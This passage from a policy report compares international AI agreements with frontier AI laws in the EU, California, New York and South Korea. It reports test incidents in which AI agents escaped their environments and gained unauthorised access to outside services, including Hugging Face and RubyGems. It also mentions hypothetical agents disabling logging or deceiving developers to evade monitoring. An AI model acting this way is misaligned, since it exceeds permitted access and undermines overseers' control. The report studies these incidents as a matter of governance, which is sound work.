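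Attention to frontier risk in the summit texts therefore grew from 2023 to 2024 and then fell sharply. The names of the summits also changed, from safety to action to impact. The leaders at Seoul wanted an international network for the science of AI safety. That network survives in altered form as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that does not include "safety". Schwab and colleagues list it among the processes that countries without frontier developers have helped to shape.

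This decline in diplomacy doesn't show that governments had lost interest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the Californian and New York laws all came after the Paris summit, in the second half of 2025. The broader agenda also suited countries that see access to AI as the more urgent problem, and more of them signed the later texts. But by early 2026 the summits had stopped adding detail to what governments expected of frontier developers.

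### The United States and China in 2026

Frontier models returned to diplomacy through talks between the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. In May 2026, after President Trump visited China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and President Xi had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) listed the risks of increasingly powerful frontier models among the subjects and quoted an expectation that negotiators would try to agree on basic terms, "like what defines a frontier AI model".

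What the governments published in September was much less precise. During Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for incidents. Each government issued its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
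| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so its use in the American version does not imply that the talks were only about extremely powerful systems. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that according to the White House, both sides had agreed to use the new term. The State Council kept "AI" in its English text, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither government's wording on the dialogue defines a frontier model.

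If an American company's AI agent broke into computers at a Chinese power station, a quick explanation through the channel might prevent Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack. But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. The published wording does not require either country to report an incident or to collect information about one from its companies.

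Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that military decisions using AI should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved".

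The word "involved" doesn't specify how much control humans must have. It covers an officer who approves each strike and, arguably, one who sets the rules in advance and lets the system choose its targets. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

The September announcements, which both governments did put in writing, commit the two countries to little more than talking to each other.

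### Class, conduct and force

The three tests give very different results for these texts, except on force.

| Text | Singles out powerful models? | Conduct specific to them? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Code, 2023 | Yes, without a threshold | Partly | No |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, with a definition | Only in general terms | No |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Barely: uses the term without defining it | No | No |
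| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes, with examples of dangerous capabilities | Yes, mainly for governments | No |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | Yes, with a definition | Yes, for the companies that signed | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | No | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | No | No | No |
| US–China announcements, September 2026 | No | No | No |
| US–China understanding, November 2026 | No: concerns military use | No | No |

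The Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closest to a tailored obligation. Much of the text could go into a statute if "shall" replaced "will" and a regulator approved the thresholds. Currently, a company that released a model above its own threshold would break a public promise, but breaking that promise would not in itself violate international law.

The governments' nearest equivalent is the Seoul ministerial statement, in which ministers "recognise our role" in establishing frameworks for frontier risks. This wording does not oblige them to legislate, so a government that signed the statement and never passed a frontier law would not be in breach of anything. A duty to legislate would have moved the decision about thresholds from companies to the state.

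## How are the international instruments monitored and enforced?

Governments and companies mostly report on themselves under the international instruments. No international body can inspect a frontier developer, fine it or order it to withdraw a model. The Framework Convention provides for a conference of governments and national oversight bodies. The voluntary texts depend on published reports and on the embarrassment a bad or missing report might cause.

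### The convention's follow-up mechanism

Under Article 23, the Conference of the Parties can recommend interpretations of the convention, identify problems in how it works, propose amendments and consider the effects of parties' declarations. It could therefore ask whether the "other appropriate measures" that Ukraine chose address risks from private companies. The Council of Europe's drafters wrote that parties should take the conference's recommendations into account in good faith, but a party that did so and still disagreed would not be in breach.

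The conference should meet periodically but has no fixed timetable. The Council of Europe's Secretary General can convene it only if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member states' governments, asks for a meeting. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so a single party could delay them by objecting.

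Article 24 requires each party to report to the conference within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. The report must cover what the party has done about AI activities by public authorities and by private actors. The conference will choose the format. If the convention took effect on 1 May 2027, as in the earlier example, the first reports would be due by 1 May 2029. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in those two years. The drafters also encouraged parties to invite reports from signatories that have not ratified, so the United States could describe its measures without ratifying.

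Article 25 requires parties to exchange information about AI's risks and benefits and to help one another carry out the convention. They should also involve academics, companies and civil society where appropriate, and support states that have not joined.

Most supervision would happen at the national level, under Article 26. Each party to the convention must have effective mechanisms to oversee compliance. It can assign this to existing bodies, such as a data protection authority or an equality commission, or create new ones. These bodies must act independently and impartially, and have enough powers, expertise and money to do the job. The drafters interpreted independence flexibly and accepted oversight functions inside government bodies that already supervise AI.

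Article 26 calls for technical knowledge but doesn't specify knowledge of frontier models. A data protection authority might have expertise in personal data but no staff who could judge whether a model helps with weapons. National law would determine whether the authority could demand test results from a developer, enter its offices or fine it.

If two parties disagree about the convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. They can take the matter to the Conference of the Parties if both agree, but the conference only advises. If Norway believed that the United Kingdom was ignoring the risks from a London developer, the United Kingdom would have to seek a settlement with Norway, but the convention would give Norway no right to bring the dispute before a tribunal.

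The convention therefore has no inspectors, fines or court of its own. Complaints under Article 14 go to national authorities, and a person whose complaint fails cannot take a company or the government to an international body set up by the treaty. The conference's harshest measure is to limit a state's participation after the Council of Europe has disqualified that state from membership for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law. This measure has little to do with how the state regulates AI.

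### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights might give the AI convention some indirect force. The court hears complaints against the Council of Europe's 46 member states under the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind those states. It cannot rule on breaches of the AI convention, but it often interprets the human rights convention in light of other international law.

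In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), a case about the right of municipal workers to form a union and bargain collectively, the European Court of Human Rights relied partly on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted. It held that other international instruments could be evidence of developing common standards even if the state in the case had not ratified all of them.

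The court could use the AI convention in the same way, perhaps even before it is in force. If a state refused someone a benefit on a model's recommendation and gave no explanation, the applicant could argue that Article 14 reflects what European governments now regard as a minimum safeguard. If someone carried out an attack planned with a model's help, victims' families could argue that the state had failed to protect life. They might cite Article 16, on identifying and mitigating risks, as evidence of what a reasonable government would have done.

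The argument about the benefit claim is stronger, because Article 14 describes a fairly definite safeguard for an individual. Article 16 leaves so much to each state that a court would struggle to derive a standard for frontier developers from it. Governments could also point out that the drafters did not intend any provision to create new human rights obligations. In either case, the applicant would be complaining about a state, normally after years in the national courts, and the developer would not be a party. The United States and China are outside the court's jurisdiction. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court found violations of a peaceful protester's rights to privacy and free expression after the police used facial recognition to identify and arrest him. That case concerned a state's own use of AI, so it is only indirect evidence of how the court would judge a state's failure to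 control a private developer.

### Policy reviews, readiness assessments and incidents

The OECD follows up on its Recommendation mostly by collecting and comparing national policies. According to Hoxtell, the OECD's AI Policy Observatory had recorded more than 1,300 national and international policies by 2025, the vast majority of them non-binding. Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI, which has partnered with the OECD, have since welcomed the OECD's plans to expand this tracking. The database helps governments see what others have tried, but it is less useful for judging compliance because it counts both a plan to train teachers in AI and a statute with penalties as policies.

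UNESCO has a somewhat firmer basis for questioning governments, because its constitution requires member states to report on what they have done about its recommendations. They must therefore report on the AI Recommendation, even though they have no duty to follow it. UNESCO's voluntary Readiness Assessment examines a country's laws, social conditions, economy, education and research, and technical infrastructure. It might show that a country has no authority able to supervise AI, but because it assesses countries, it would not show whether a developer there had tested its latest model properly.

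The OECD also tracks harm from AI. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a framework the OECD released in early 2025 so that countries could record AI incidents in compatible ways. The framework supports both mandatory and voluntary reporting through the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor draws on news coverage, which is a reasonable source for a chatbot scandal or a self-driving car crash. But journalists might never hear about an AI agent turning off the logging software on its developer's own servers, and neither the OECD nor the UNESCO text obliges the company to tell anyone.

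Another OECD instrument, its guidelines for multinational enterprises, comes closest to providing an international complaints process against companies. Each government that adheres to the guidelines must maintain a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints from trade unions, campaign groups and others. The office can offer mediation and publish a statement, but it can't fine a company or make it change its conduct. A complainant could cite the OECD's 2026 due diligence guidance against a frontier developer that had ignored an obvious risk.

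### What companies report under the Hiroshima Code

The Hiroshima Code has the most developed reporting system of the voluntary texts. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* explains that ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, called for monitoring in March 2024, and the G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor voluntary adoption of the Code. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

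Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study published by the Brookings Institution, counted 39 questions in the original version, under seven themes:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- publishing information about advanced AI systems
- company governance and handling of incidents
- labelling and tracing AI-generated content
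- research on safety and social risks
- using AI for wider human benefit

Many questions asked whether an organisation did something, without asking how. Companies could answer at any length and describe a single model or the whole business. Version 2.0, which the OECD launched in May 2026, combines tick-box answers with written descriptions. It also has different questions for model developers, application developers and deployers, and covers AI agents. The OECD (2026) says the new version extends the framework "beyond large model developers", with particular attention to small and medium-sized businesses.

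By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Amazon reported only in 2025, and Cohere reported for the first time in 2026. Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek did not report in either year. Participants had to be based in a country that belonged to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adhered to the OECD Recommendation. China met none of these conditions, so DeepSeek probably could not have taken part.

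The other participants included the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. Their reports add nothing to what is known about frontier models, though they may well be useful to similar organisations. Six of the sixteen companies that originally signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul had filed a Hiroshima report in either year.

More than fifty organisations pledged in May 2026 to report under the new version, according to a list the OECD (2026) published at the launch. About twenty had done so by the end of November, but the rest, including Mistral and Amazon, had not. It is too early to call these pledges broken, because they had no deadline and reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 will still count towards the OECD's next analysis.

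### Does anyone check the answers?

According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify only that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work; they do not assess the substance. Each organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD states that a listing does not certify compliance with the Code.

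The pilot's rules allow the OECD to remove an organisation from its public list for reasons that include knowingly giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report, and going more than a year without submitting a new report. Amazon's only report dates from 31 October 2025, so it could already have been removed on the last of these grounds. But the OECD can remove an organisation for false answers only if someone discovers that they are false, and the rules don't make anyone responsible for checking.

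### What the reports contain

The OECD and outside researchers have analysed the first reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, based on the first twenty, found that developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, and that larger technology companies had more advanced evaluation methods. Techniques for tracing AI-generated content were still limited. Several participants thought reporting had helped their technical, legal and executive staff coordinate.

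Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses from the AI community and held interviews. They found most answers in the reports "high-level and difficult to verify". Organisations often failed to distinguish what they already did from what they planned or were piloting. They described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other results. Thirteen reports covered company-wide practices, ten mixed these with information about particular models, and one concentrated on a single model. A customer would therefore have had difficulty comparing two developers' testing.

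The reports also varied in length, from 9 pages to 60. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. Length is a poor guide to quality, because some companies linked to detailed documents elsewhere. But linked pages can change, which makes it hard to tell later what a company had reported. Bogen and colleagues also noticed that developers under intense public scrutiny could give less detail in their answers than companies with fewer resources, relying instead on documents they had chosen to publish themselves.

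The newer format makes counting easier. OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, published in November 2026, covers 31 reports submitted between June and September. Its follow-up, *Governing agentic AI*, found that 26 of the 31 organisations built or deployed AI agents, 20 of which reported specific ways to identify the risks. Only eight described assessments that covered the tools, data and other systems an agent could reach as well as the model, although the damage an agent can do depends heavily on that access. The figures still come from the organisations' own descriptions, and the sample includes many companies that use agents without developing frontier models.

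### Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Several groups have graded companies independently. The most systematic study covers the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023, an American precursor of the international texts. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies' public disclosures using a detailed guide for each commitment. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. The average for securing model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on that measure.

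These scores measure disclosure better than conduct. A company could protect its model weights well but publish nothing about how it does so, partly to avoid helping thieves. But outsiders have no reason to assume that a company is careful if it publishes nothing. The study recommends that companies publish verifiable evidence of how they meet their commitments.

The scores for the Seoul commitments are older. The promised safety frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that at least ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one by about March 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, assessed what the companies had done as well as whether they had published a framework. It concluded that most of the sixteen, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled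 every part of the promise. Both findings can be true, since a company can publish a framework that leaves out some of what it promised to include.

The newest grades come from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger control of advanced AI. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a panel of reviewers grades companies on overall safety rather than compliance with any one text. Anthropic came first with a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

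| Company | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, 2026 (to end of November) | Safety index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C |
| Google, including Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | No | No | Fourth place |
| xAI | No | No | Fail |
| Mistral | No | No, but pledged | Fail |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Fail |

The three highest-ranked companies all filed Hiroshima reports, and the three that failed did not. Companies that already had safety teams and published policies could complete the questionnaire easily and had more to gain from it, so this difference does not show that reporting made them safer. The pattern suggests that voluntary reporting reaches companies with established safety practices, which need it least.

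The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". These changes do not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which allow published revisions. Abandoning any intention of stopping would be harder to reconcile with the commitments, because they include a promise to stop. No public body is responsible for deciding whether a company has breached them.

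### The case for soft enforcement

Even if companies sometimes break their word, supporters of soft enforcement can argue that lighter procedures attract more participants, that governments can revise them quickly, and that voluntary practices are easier to turn into law once they are common.

According to Hoxtell, the argument about participation influenced the convention's negotiations, where France, Germany and many other EU governments shared the European Commission's preference for wide membership. Campaigners such as Access Now instead wanted independent oversight and enforceable rights. The negotiators' compromise has so far attracted only 21 signatories and one ratification.

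The Hiroshima Process has attracted more participants. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region among the governments that support it. But supporting the process requires little of a government, and much of the recent growth in reports has come from organisations that don't develop frontier models. Requiring frontier developers to report would presumably have deterred some governments, but it would also have covered the companies that don't currently report.

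Voluntary instruments appear to be quicker to revise than the convention. The OECD replaced its questionnaire after fifteen months and added questions on agents as companies began to use them widely. Amendments to the convention need every party's acceptance, and its drafters expected governments to negotiate a separate protocol for any major change. However, easy revision also lets companies weaken their own promises, and the weaker commitments to pause were introduced quickly too.

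The reporting questions already resemble binding rules. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026) describes a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 percent of the questions in version 2.0 concerned matters that EU rules also cover. Of those, 58 percent, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire, aligned strongly or partly with the EU rules. A company could therefore reuse much of its evidence. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, observed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their approach in the first round of reports. Some of what looks like voluntary practice may therefore be preparation for the law, so the overlap doesn't show that voluntary practice came first.

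Participants in the first round strongly opposed any ranking of their reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. Their concern is reasonable, because a company that admits a failed test could look worse than one that never ran it. But if no one checks or ranks the answers, a careless company has little to fear. As a compromise, Bogen and colleagues suggest that reports state which parts an independent auditor reviewed and what the auditor found, and that governments take good reports into account when they buy AI. These steps would add commercial pressure without a treaty, though mainly on companies that want government contracts.

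The evidence to date suggests that soft enforcement has led willing developers to describe their procedures publicly. It has worked much less well with reluctant companies, and it has not stopped leading developers from weakening their own promises.

| Instrument | Who monitors | What they report | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, not yet in force | Conference of the Parties; national oversight bodies | Each party's measures on public and private AI activities, within two years and then periodically | Negotiation between states; for companies, whatever national law provides |
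| OECD Recommendation | OECD | National policies; incidents in the news | No formal penalty |
| OECD due diligence guidance | National Contact Points, if someone complains under the guidelines for multinational enterprises | The complaint and its outcome | Mediation or a public statement |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO | Governments' action on the text; voluntary readiness assessments | No formal penalty |
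| Hiroshima Code | OECD, which does not check the substance | Companies' accounts of their own practices, yearly | Possible removal from the OECD's public list |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No official monitor; watchdogs and researchers | Companies' safety frameworks | Public criticism |

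## What do the frontier laws require that the international texts do not?

A company that breaks its Seoul commitments faces little more than criticism. Under the frontier laws, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for departing from its own published safety framework, and the European Commission can fine one that fails to reduce the risks of its most capable models. These laws already apply in the EU, California and South Korea, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. All four use training compute to decide which models to cover, but their thresholds and duties differ.

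### How the EU picks out powerful models

The AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, and the lower tier covers all of them. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality", which is hard to measure, so the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test. A model normally counts if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can produce language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to count, even if its training exceeded that figure.

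The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, as reproduced by the German firm DATUREX, models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to belong in this tier.

A company whose model reaches this figure, or that learns it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also put a model below the figure into the upper tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It would consider factors such as the model's size, benchmark results and how many businesses use it. Article 51 also lets the Commission change the figure as training methods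 and hardware improve, without a new Act.

The compute figure is a starting point in EU law, and officials can include models below it or exempt models above it, whereas no one has that role under the Hiroshima Code.

### Duties in the two tiers

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models in both tiers. They must:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model
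- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. These duties are binding on model developers, and none of the international texts imposes such duties. But they can apply to models far behind the frontier, so on the three tests they are tailored to general-purpose models rather than frontier models.

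Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out the duties specific to frontier models. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack and theft.

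If the company whose model helped novices culture a pathogen sold access in the EU, Article 55 would require it to run that kind of test, act on the result and document both. Under Article 16 of the Framework Convention, a state could choose to demand the same. Article 55 passes all three tests because it already makes these steps a legal requirement.

The article still doesn't specify which dangers to test for, how good the tests must be or how much risk is too much.

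### What the Code of Practice adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies much of this detail. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, help any general-purpose provider comply with Article 53. The third, on safety and security, is only for the upper tier.

A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. It writes a framework with levels of risk and criteria for accepting them, and gives the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release. Outside evaluators normally take part. The Code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report, which run from the moment the company learns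 that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

Much of this resembles the Seoul commitments, and the company still proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But under the frontier laws, unlike the commitments, an official with legal powers reads the result.

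Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, though the duties in Article 55 still apply to it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under Article 55(2), which appears in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until a European technical standard is available, but only the standard will give a "presumption of conformity". A signatory therefore has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still reject the argument. A provider that doesn't sign has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which could easily be more work.

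Breaking the Code is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act. It would still be evidence against the company, and the Act requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

### Powers and penalties

Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, but models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Until 2 August 2026, nobody could fine a company for ignoring the duties. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

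Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching any government has claimed over frontier AI. The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. It rolled back nothing that already applied, according to a list of its changes on a website about the Act. The duties of model providers had applied for almost a year by then, so they remain in place. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office's role in supervising products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

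### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers in the systemic-risk tier received additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

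OpenAI and Anthropic have since come under closer scrutiny. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

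The companies have a plausible defence because both incidents happened during tests, and the AI Act, much like the Framework Convention, excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission told Soares (2026) that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, answered that the Act is "product legislation" built around placing things on the market, so applying it to unreleased models raises complex questions.

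The Commission's reading fits Article 55 better, because the article expressly covers risks from "development", a word that would add little if the duties began only at release. The reading is less convincing for a model that never reaches the market. A recital in the Act suggests that purely internal use falls outside the rules if it isn't essential to a product for others and doesn't affect anyone's rights. Eight months of internal use would probably be covered, at least in hindsight, if the developer then sold the model, but might not be if the model never reached the market.

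The reporting duty has also had a mixed start. Soares writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, in which its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty does, however, give the Commission a legal basis for asking why.

### California's SB 53

Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 operations includes compute that the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by moving work to those later stages.

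Anyone who trains a model above the threshold, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". The heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts a university or a start-up from much of the paperwork. It also means that two companies with equally dangerous models can have quite different duties, which is hard to justify on safety grounds alone.

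The law addresses "catastrophic risk," which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

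A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for these risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased model weights. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Smaller frontier developers must provide a simpler report on matters such as the model's intended uses.

Unlike most texts in this field, SB 53 directly addresses internal use. A company's framework must cover catastrophic risk from models that the company uses itself, and the company must send summaries of its assessments of that risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The company in the example would send two or three summaries during its eight months of internal use, if it were large enough for this requirement to apply, while the Framework Convention might require nothing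 in that period.

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of the weights and loss of control count as critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone. A model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent's break-in to another company's servers would probably not count on its own if no one was hurt.

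Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the EU's rules, which found that the two laws differ even in the kinds of harm they cover. It also found gaps, including no duty for companies to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small to report. This is a substantial omission because minor accidents may precede the worst ones.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law to their managers, the attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The Framework Convention has no such protection.

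Only the attorney general can enforce the main duties. The civil penalty is up to $1 million for each violation, and the penalty clause refers only to large developers. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue. Violations include a large developer's failure to follow its own framework, so if a company copied its Seoul promise to stop into its Californian framework and then ignored it, the state could take it to court.

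SB 53 requires a company to have a framework, disclose it and follow it, but the framework may be weak. The company can also rewrite it, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not forbid the release of a dangerous model.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law was originally stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of the text, and the amendments that followed in March 2026 removed the prohibition.

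New York's amended Act closely follows California's law, with the same 10^26 threshold, the same $500 million revenue test and a similar requirement to publish a framework. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and large developers must file information about themselves with that office. The maximum penalties are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

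A large company that already complies with SB 53 will have to change little, except that its incident team will need to work faster. The small amount of change was presumably part of the appeal for the industry.

### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's framework act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it concerns support for the industry, notices to users of generative AI, and "high-impact" uses such as medical care. But Article 32 sets safety duties for AI systems whose training compute exceeds a threshold in a presidential decree. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry.

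The decree sets the figure at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. A system must meet all of them, so the Korean class is likely to be the smallest of the four.

Enforcement is also the lightest. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). The government announced that it would not impose any fines for at least a year. A frontier developer would care much more about the order and the publicity around it than about the fine.

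Article 32 passes all three tests, though it barely passes the one on conduct. Its duties are as general as those in Article 16 of the Framework Convention, but they apply directly to the companies.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government could block the Californian and New York laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed other agencies to look for ways to withhold funds from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state rules on AI development.

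An executive order can direct federal officials, but overriding a state statute takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. Neither had displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act by the spring of 2026, though the risk to both laws is still considerable. If Congress overrode them without a comparable replacement, the United States, which has the most frontier developers, would have no frontier law, and American companies would owe frontier-specific duties only where they sold their models abroad.

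### Two models under four laws

Suppose a company trains two general-purpose models and sells access to both in all four jurisdictions. Training Model A takes 3 x 10^25 operations, and training Model B takes 2 x 10^26. On the ten thousand chips from the earlier example, which together perform 10^19 operations a second, training would take about five weeks for A and nearly eight months for B.

| Law | Model A: 3 x 10^25 | Model B: 2 x 10^26 |
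|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered: three times the threshold | Covered: twenty times the threshold |
| California SB 53 | Not covered: 30 percent of the threshold | Covered: twice the threshold; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Not covered | Covered, with the main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| South Korea | Not covered | Passes the compute test, but must also meet the other conditions |

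If the company's revenue is $300 million and it has no affiliates, it must meet the full set of EU duties for both models. In California, it must provide a basic report and report incidents for B, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to do so.

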